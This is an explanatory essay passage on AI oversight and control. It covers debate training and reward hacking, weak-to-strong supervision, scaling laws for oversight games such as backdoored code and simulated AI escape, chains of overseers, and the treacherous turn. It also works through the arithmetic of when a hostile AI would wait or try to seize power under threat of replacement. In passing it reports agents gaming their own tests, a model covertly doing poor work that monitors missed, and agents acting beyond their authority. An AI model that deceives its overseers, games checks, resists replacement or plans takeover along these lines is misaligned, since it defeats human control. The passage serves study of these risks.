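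Developers could also use debate while they train a model. In ordinary training with AI feedback, a judge model scores each answer, and the model being trained learns to produce answers that score well, whether or not they are right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using a weaker, fixed judge. With ordinary feedback, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. When the model also learned to criticise its own solutions in debates, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and ordinary feedback.

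These debates worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's statements. Without a limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem, even when the solution was correct. The researchers think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Even if the weaker side writes the rules, it may have to keep revising them.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

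A weak overseer's answers may be useful even without a debate. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes how Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on the answers of a GPT-2-level model, including the wrong ones. The stronger model outperformed the weaker one. It had already learned a great deal in its earlier training, so the weaker model's answers mainly had to show it what the task was.

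Researchers measure this with the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score after training on correct answers − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 80%, and training on correct answers would have brought the student to 90%, the student recovers 20 of the 30 points, or 67%.

The student can ignore the teacher's random mistakes more easily than consistent ones. If a teacher mislabels one wolf as a dog, the student may still learn the difference, but a teacher who calls every wolf a dog is teaching a different task. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for a simplified model, the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* also cites experiments with language models in which training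 on too many of the teacher's answers eventually wiped out the gain. People who judge a more capable system probably make consistent mistakes too, since they share many blind spots.

In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI could improve these methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. A team of Claude agents then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement disappeared in production. The agents had also gamed some of their own tests in ways Anthropic had not expected. Anthropic concluded that designing good tests is becoming the hardest part of such research, and METR's staff still found AI to be bad at this work in November.

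### How each side's skill grows

These experiments compare particular pairs of models, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the difference in capability grows. They used games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent that tries to defeat the oversight, called Houdini. They measured each model's general skill by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models based on people's votes between their answers. For each game, they also gave every model separate ratings as Guard and Houdini.

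They expected skill at any one game to depend on general skill in three phases. A model below some minimum can't play properly, so a little more general skill doesn't help. Above the minimum, its rating in the game rises steadily. Once it plays perfectly, further general skill makes no difference. In symbols, if g is a model's general rating, its rating in the game is

- E₁, if g is at most g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
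- E₂, if g is at least g₂.

The slope α measures how much a model's skill in the game rises with its general skill. If α is 0.5, a model that gains 200 points of general skill gains 100 points in the game. Under the Elo formula, that would raise its chance against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then answering each move with the number that makes the two moves add up to 5, which brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. The researchers had language models write programs to play the game, then had the programs compete. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general skill, and levelled off among models that had found the perfect strategy. A few of the weaker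 models didn't fit the curve well.

The flat top of the curve is good news for an overseer that can reach it, since a more intelligent opponent can't beat perfect play. Arthur reached it in the cola test with nothing but a coin. The four oversight games were harder, and general skill affected the two sides differently:

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating as general skill rises | Opponent's rating as general skill rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
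|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | as one of five villagers, help identify a hidden killer | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | recognise programs with a deliberate hidden fault | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a company's AI from escaping in a simulated story | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

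Debate's score of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds. The ratings in the table for Debate come from a set of questions about common misconceptions. On another set, neither side's rating changed much with general skill.

The percentages are also estimates, not counts of games. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the ratings and calculated the chance of success, assuming the overseers used the best number of steps in the kind of chain described below. The 400-point gap is larger than the 274 points between the strongest and weakest models they tested, so the estimates extend the lines beyond the data. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and today's are far more capable.

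Two of the games also measured something other than skill at deception. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents more often produced a fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to recognise. In Wargames, both sides only described what they would do, and a third model decided whether the AI had escaped. An AI might describe a good escape that it couldn't carry out, or do far better in a real network than in a story.

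Even with these weaknesses, the comparison is useful for designing oversight. Designers should ideally choose a game in which the overseer has an advantage at equal general skill, and in which general skill helps the overseer more than the opponent. People could then improve their position by building better overseers, even while the systems they check improve. Debate met the second condition in these tests, although Engels and colleagues warn that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

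### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap is too large for one overseer, people could use a chain of overseers. A trusted model would check a slightly stronger one, which would check a stronger one still, and so on up to the system people are worried about. Every check has to succeed, because a dangerous model that passed its check would oversee the next model.

Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general skill, and each point of general skill adds one point to either side's rating in the game (both slopes are 1). Suppose also that the first overseer's rating as a Guard equals the final system's rating as a Houdini, which Engels and colleagues call a domain gap of 0. The overseer can match the system in the game despite having less general skill because the game favours overseers by 400 points when general skill is equal.

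If the chain has n steps of equal size, each overseer faces a model 400/n points above it, and its remaining advantage in the game is 400 − 400/n. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

[1/(1 + 10^(−1 + 1/n))]^n.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Overseer's advantage in the game | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
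| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

The second step helps because it raises the success rate of each check from 50% to 76%. Further steps narrow the gaps but improve each check by less. Even an overseer checking a model exactly as capable as itself has an advantage of only 400 points, so no check succeeds more than 91% of the time. Each extra step therefore adds another check with at least a 9% chance of failing, which soon outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap.

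The choice of game matters more than the length of the oversight chain. A game that gives overseers a larger advantage can support a longer chain. If the two sides are evenly matched at equal general skill, no step can succeed more than half the time, and adding steps lowers the overall chance of success.

This calculation assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. But a model that escaped detection at the second step might deliberately approve a dangerous successor at the third, or several overseers might share a weakness.

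People would also have to repeat the process as they built new systems. Engels and colleagues point out that if each chain fails with probability p, and one failure means losing control for good, the chance of keeping control after k chains is (1 − p)^k. With one chain a year and a 10% chance of failure, people would have an even chance of losing control within about seven years. With a 1% chance of failure, it would take about 69 years to reach an even chance. The best chain in the table fails 42% of the time, so after two such chains people would probably have lost control.

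### Deciding when to check

Even a good overseer can't check everything, because human attention is expensive. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them are risky, and each risky action has a 50% chance of going wrong. If a mistake costs $50 and a check costs $1, checking nothing costs $500 on average and checking everything costs $1,000. Checking only the risky actions costs $20, but it requires knowing which ones they are.

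*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game from one decision to a long series of them. At each step, the AI chooses either to act on its own ("play") or to "ask". At the same time, a person chooses either to trust the AI or to oversee it. The person can change or stop an action only when the AI asks and the person oversees. Both sides learn from experience when oversight is worthwhile.

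Overman and Bayati proved two theorems about this game. The first assumes that asking is a burden for the AI, and that whenever either player changes its own behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as a single score shared by both players. Then, if the AI gains by acting on its own more often, the person doesn't lose by it. The second theorem assumes that both sides receive the same reward, which penalises unsafe actions and oversight. Then, among all the safe ways for the two to behave, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither side can improve on it by changing its own behaviour while keeping things safe.

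In a simple test, Overman and Bayati put lava in the way of an AI that had already learned a route across a grid. The simulated human overseer didn't know where the AI was going and could only choose at random among moves that avoided the lava. After further training, the AI asked for help near the lava, the overseer stepped in there, and the AI reached its goal without any unsafe moves. The overseer was useful even though it was very bad at the task itself. The researchers then used two language models as the AI and the overseer in more realistic tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and training again reduced unsafe actions.

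The game offers no protection against a hostile AI that doesn't want oversight, because the AI could choose never to ask for it. Overman and Bayati gave the person no way to stop an AI that acts without asking, because they wanted to study what would make it ask voluntarily. They treat the theorems' assumptions as instructions for designers, who would have to build an AI whose incentives really follow the shared score.

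### Oversight inside a company

AI companies sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm inside the company by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it wasn't good enough at avoiding detection and didn't understand its own situation well enough.

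Part of this argument depends on human oversight. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as good at hiding its actions as the best humans. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument for about four person-months and concluded, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, that it assumed effective oversight without providing evidence for it. The safety case doesn't describe who checks what in practice, or how often they notice a problem.

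Barrett and colleagues answered the claim about employees by citing cases where ordinary controls failed even though nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012 also began with a single bad software change. An AI with access to the same kind of system might cause similar harm even if it had very little skill at deception.

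They also doubt that an AI is much like an employee. It can work faster than people can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers who receive hundreds of alerts may stop reading them carefully, and people who have seen a system succeed many times tend to approve its next proposal. A capable system might also persuade its reviewers to relax the rules. The professor testing his students has none of these problems, because his test is short and he knows which answer to expect.

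The review was limited because the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They praised the company for publishing the safety case and consider its gaps typical of the field.

More direct evidence that companies' monitoring can fail came in November 2026, when OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed cases in which one of its models covertly did poor work. Barrett and colleagues recommend that companies measure how well their reviewers and monitors perform against systems that are trying to get past them, under conditions close to real use. They also want evidence that layers of oversight fail independently, because extra layers add little protection if they all miss the same things.

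## How timing changes the outcome

An overseer that can check this year's AI system may not be able to check next year's, so the outcome of a contest depends partly on its timing. At first, people own nearly all the factories, weapons and computers, and the most capable system may be only slightly better than they are at the skills that matter. Later, people may have handed much of the economy to AI, and each new generation of systems may have widened the gap in capability.

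Both sides can foresee a shift in power toward a hostile system. The shift gives the system a reason to delay conflict, but it can break a bargain by giving people a reason to act early.

### Waiting until strong

An AI with a hostile objective might cooperate while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it was strong enough to win, it would act on the same objective without warning. Bostrom named this the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*.

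Bostrom describes how a good safety record could mislead careful people. In his scenario, early AI systems cause accidents and each more capable generation causes fewer, so engineers reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer. They also test new systems in a closed environment and release the ones that behave well. Their conclusion may be correct for every system too weak to plan around the tests, but it doesn't extend to a system that understands that good behaviour will get it released.

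Suppose one system in ten has a hostile objective. If hostile systems fail a test half the time and all the others pass, the chance that a passing system is hostile falls from 10% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. If the hostile systems recognise the test and always pass, the chance stays at 10%. Some recent models already recognise tests fairly often.

A treacherous turn is hard to carry out, however. The system has to hide its plans from everyone who reads its records, keep its objective while its developers continue to train it, and judge its own strength without testing it openly. The models that took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 2026 were evidently not following such a strategy, since they risked exposure for minor tasks. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but a more patient system would have left no such incidents to find.

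### Acting early under threat of replacement

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that a model expecting its developer to replace it within months can't wait until it is sure of winning. Its best option may be to rebel as soon as it has any chance of success.

A simple calculation shows when a system should wait. Suppose that an attempt to seize power has a 0.2 probability of success now and a 0.6 probability next year. Success is worth 1 to the system, and every other outcome is worth 0. If there is a 0.5 chance that people will replace or catch it during the year, waiting is worth

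0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3,

which is more than 0.2, so the system waits. If the chance is 0.7, waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the system acts now. In general, if p₁ is the chance of success now, p₂ the chance next year and q the chance of replacement or capture before then, the system waits when

(1 − q) × p₂ > p₁.

With these figures, it waits if q is below two-thirds. The outcomes for people are as follows:

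| Chance of replacement or capture within the year | The system's best choice | It succeeds | It tries and fails | It never tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | wait | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 50% | wait | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 70% | act now | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 90% | act now | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Faster replacement leads a system to try to seize power earlier, in a weaker attempt that is more likely to fail. It lowers the system's chance of success from 60% to 20%, but no further, because the system can always act immediately. It also makes a visible failure much more likely. Seeing one system try to seize power would give people far better evidence of the danger than any test result could.

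If a company built a new system with the same objective every year, and each one acted immediately with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the first three succeeded would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If people stopped building such systems after the first failure, the chance would be 20%. Even a failed attempt could do enormous harm. A system that acted immediately would have no time to build its own factories or weapons, so it would probably exploit existing weaknesses, for example by attacking power grids, blackmailing officials or getting someone to make a known pathogen.

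Bostrom notes that an AI could also be indifferent to its own end if it expected its developers to give the next system a similar objective. Suppose that a quiet replacement is worth 0.1 to the system because its successor will partly share its objective, while a failed attempt is still worth 0 because it would prompt people to train the successor differently. With a 0.7 chance of replacement, waiting is now worth 0.18 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, so the system waits. Its chance of success falls from 20% to 18%, but there is a 70% chance that it is replaced without trying anything, in which case people would get no warning and the successor would inherit part of its objective.

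### One powerful system or several

A rival AI could also overtake a system that waits. This gives the first very capable system a reason to act against the others while it is still ahead.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A side could have such a lead and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom thinks an AI might be less hesitant, because it might lack the aversion to risk and the internal disagreements that restrain governments.

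Whether the first powerful system would shut out its rivals, or several would balance one another, is what the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the polarity problem. In their basic model there are two AI systems that both seek power. The leader prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the follower prepares a defence as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if the defence isn't ready. The leader therefore ends up alone if

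attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the follower's development is behind the leader's. Suppose that the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30 days to prepare. If a defence takes 10 days, the follower is ready on day 25 and survives. If it takes 20 days, the follower would be ready on day 35, five days too late.

Because the times are uncertain, the model can also give the probability that the leader shuts out its rival. This is about 17% if the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 10, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 days.

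In the model, the attacker has the advantage because a defender that works just as fast still has to make up the lag. The time each system takes to become powerful doesn't matter if it is the same for both, because it delays the attack and the defence equally. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take days. With the probabilities they assign, there is at least a 92% chance that one system ends up alone.

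Lags of months are plausible. The writer nostalgebraist says in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and dominated for a while, until Anthropic's sped up in late 2025 and caught up. But it is a much stronger assumption that an attack could permanently disable every rival within days. If the attack required new factories or the cooperation of armies, it might take years, and a follower a few months behind would have time to prepare. The model also leaves out bargaining, repeated attacks and third parties.

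Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with several powerful systems, since some might be on their side, and even a weak party can have influence in a coalition. They acknowledge that a long war between AI systems could kill people who had no part in it. Their view therefore depends on such wars being rare.

The same inequality can also describe people defending themselves, if the lag is the time they take to notice an attack. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and people need 15 days to respond. They are safe if they notice it within 14 days, but too late if noticing takes 20. A treacherous turn lengthens this lag. Defences built in advance shorten or remove it, so it matters a lot whether people prepare before the first dangerous system exists.

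### Losing control before any open conflict

People may also lose their chance to respond long before anyone attacks. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it, and that this could come years before an AI openly takes power.

A chess position can be lost twenty moves before checkmate. KataGo often detected the danger to its ring of stones only one move before losing them, when it was usually too late to save them. People might similarly feel in control because nothing has gone wrong yet, even though they can no longer correct the AI.

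AI systems could become too costly for a government to shut down even if they never deceive anyone. Suppose that shutting down a country's AI systems would cost 1% of its economic output this year, that this cost doubles every year as more businesses come to depend on them, and that voters would accept a loss of up to 20% to remove a serious but unproven threat. The cost reaches 16% after four years and 32% after five. From then on, the government could still shut the systems down but would not do so without much stronger evidence, so a hostile AI would only need to avoid providing that evidence.

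If Kokotajlo is right, forecasts of a takeover are a poor guide to how long people have to prevent it. For example, a six-year plan is too slow if a takeover is ten years away but the point of no return is five years away. The point of no return is also hard to identify, because it depends on what people would be willing to do as well as on what AI can do.

### How fast AI is improving

The pace of progress determines how long people have at each stage, and it can also change a hostile system's plans. If waiting a year would raise the system's chance of success only from 20% to 25%, it should act now whenever its risk of being replaced or caught during that year is above 20%. If waiting would raise its chance to 60%, it should wait unless that risk is above 67%. Fast progress gives a system more reason to wait if the system itself keeps improving. A model that its developers have stopped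 training might face better guards every month, so its chances could fall while it waited.

Some evidence about the pace comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text before it learns to act as an assistant. Researchers measure its errors by the "loss", the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a 50% chance, and 0.51 if it always gave it a 60% chance.

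In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

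This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable because of what happened after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, so progress in those years was much faster than the loss suggests. Two broader capability indices show no comparable break in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap between perplexity and capability measures, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

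The sudden drop in loss may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released all the research from that period at once. On this view, people did most of the work, and progress should slow again once the backlog is gone. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing than this one. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small.

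*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November report on its investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

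nostalgebraist questions that explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it, and the usual explanation is that the company began training models to reason. Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up a year later. The cause matters for forecasting, because a new training method could produce a single increase, whereas AI that improves AI research could keep increasing the pace.

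The 2024 speed-up did not appear on every measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on a measure based on WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. AI had automated some of the work, but people remained involved. On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also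 reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

The two statements may be compatible. If coding takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its original time. That makes the project only about 1.4 times as fast, although the change would seem enormous to the programmers. Figures for code can therefore exaggerate progress in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, far more than METR's estimate of a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that this outcome isn't inevitable.

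### Whether progress would feed on itself

If AI could do all AI research, very little time might pass between the arrival of a system people could defeat and one they couldn't. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the possible feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI has to do more research, that research has to increase the total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce more capable AI.

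If gains in capability contributed only weakly to further research, the feedback loop between them would fade out. Suppose one round of research adds 10 points of capability, and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and they never total more than 50. If each round instead adds 120% as much as the one before, the gains keep growing until something else stops them.

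Because of METR's report, Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. His view of what would happen next changed less. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without exhausting the computing power available for experiments, which is evidence that computing power is not yet a hard limit. But it could still become one later, and some new methods may work only in very large training runs.

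Ord described a different possible limit in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He said much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small, testable improvements, which current models may be able to make, or from rare creative ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can produce.

Forecasters still disagree widely about how soon AI will match or surpass human experts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Two weeks earlier, Patel had announced that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

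A government that prepared for 2040 would be ten years late if Patel were right. If it prepared for 2030 and Erdil were right, it would have spent money too early, but its defences might still be useful. The case for starting early is therefore stronger for defences that stay useful than for measures that become more expensive or more oppressive the longer they last.

### Stopping a model before release

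People have the most control over a model before its release, when it runs only on its developer's computers and no customers depend on it. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

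The decision shows that a company can reject a finished model at a commercial cost. It also shows that a replacement can come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and that model later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

OpenAI could act on GPT-6.1 Astra's faults because the tests revealed them. A model that was waiting for a better moment would have tried to pass them. Delaying a release also does little by itself to stop a model that can act from inside the company, as the agents that hacked Hugging Face did. For such a model, the important decision comes earlier, when the company chooses what to train and what access to give it.

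Pachocki has proposed that companies set limits at that stage. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would commit not to train past a certain level, defined by loss and other measurements, until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This would give overseers time to catch up before the gap widened further. In response, Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and agreed that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

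He also warned that a limit based on loss would not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so companies that had reached the limit could put more effort into that instead. They could also use the delay to find better training methods, and then advance very quickly once the limit rose. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference that a limit on loss alone would miss.
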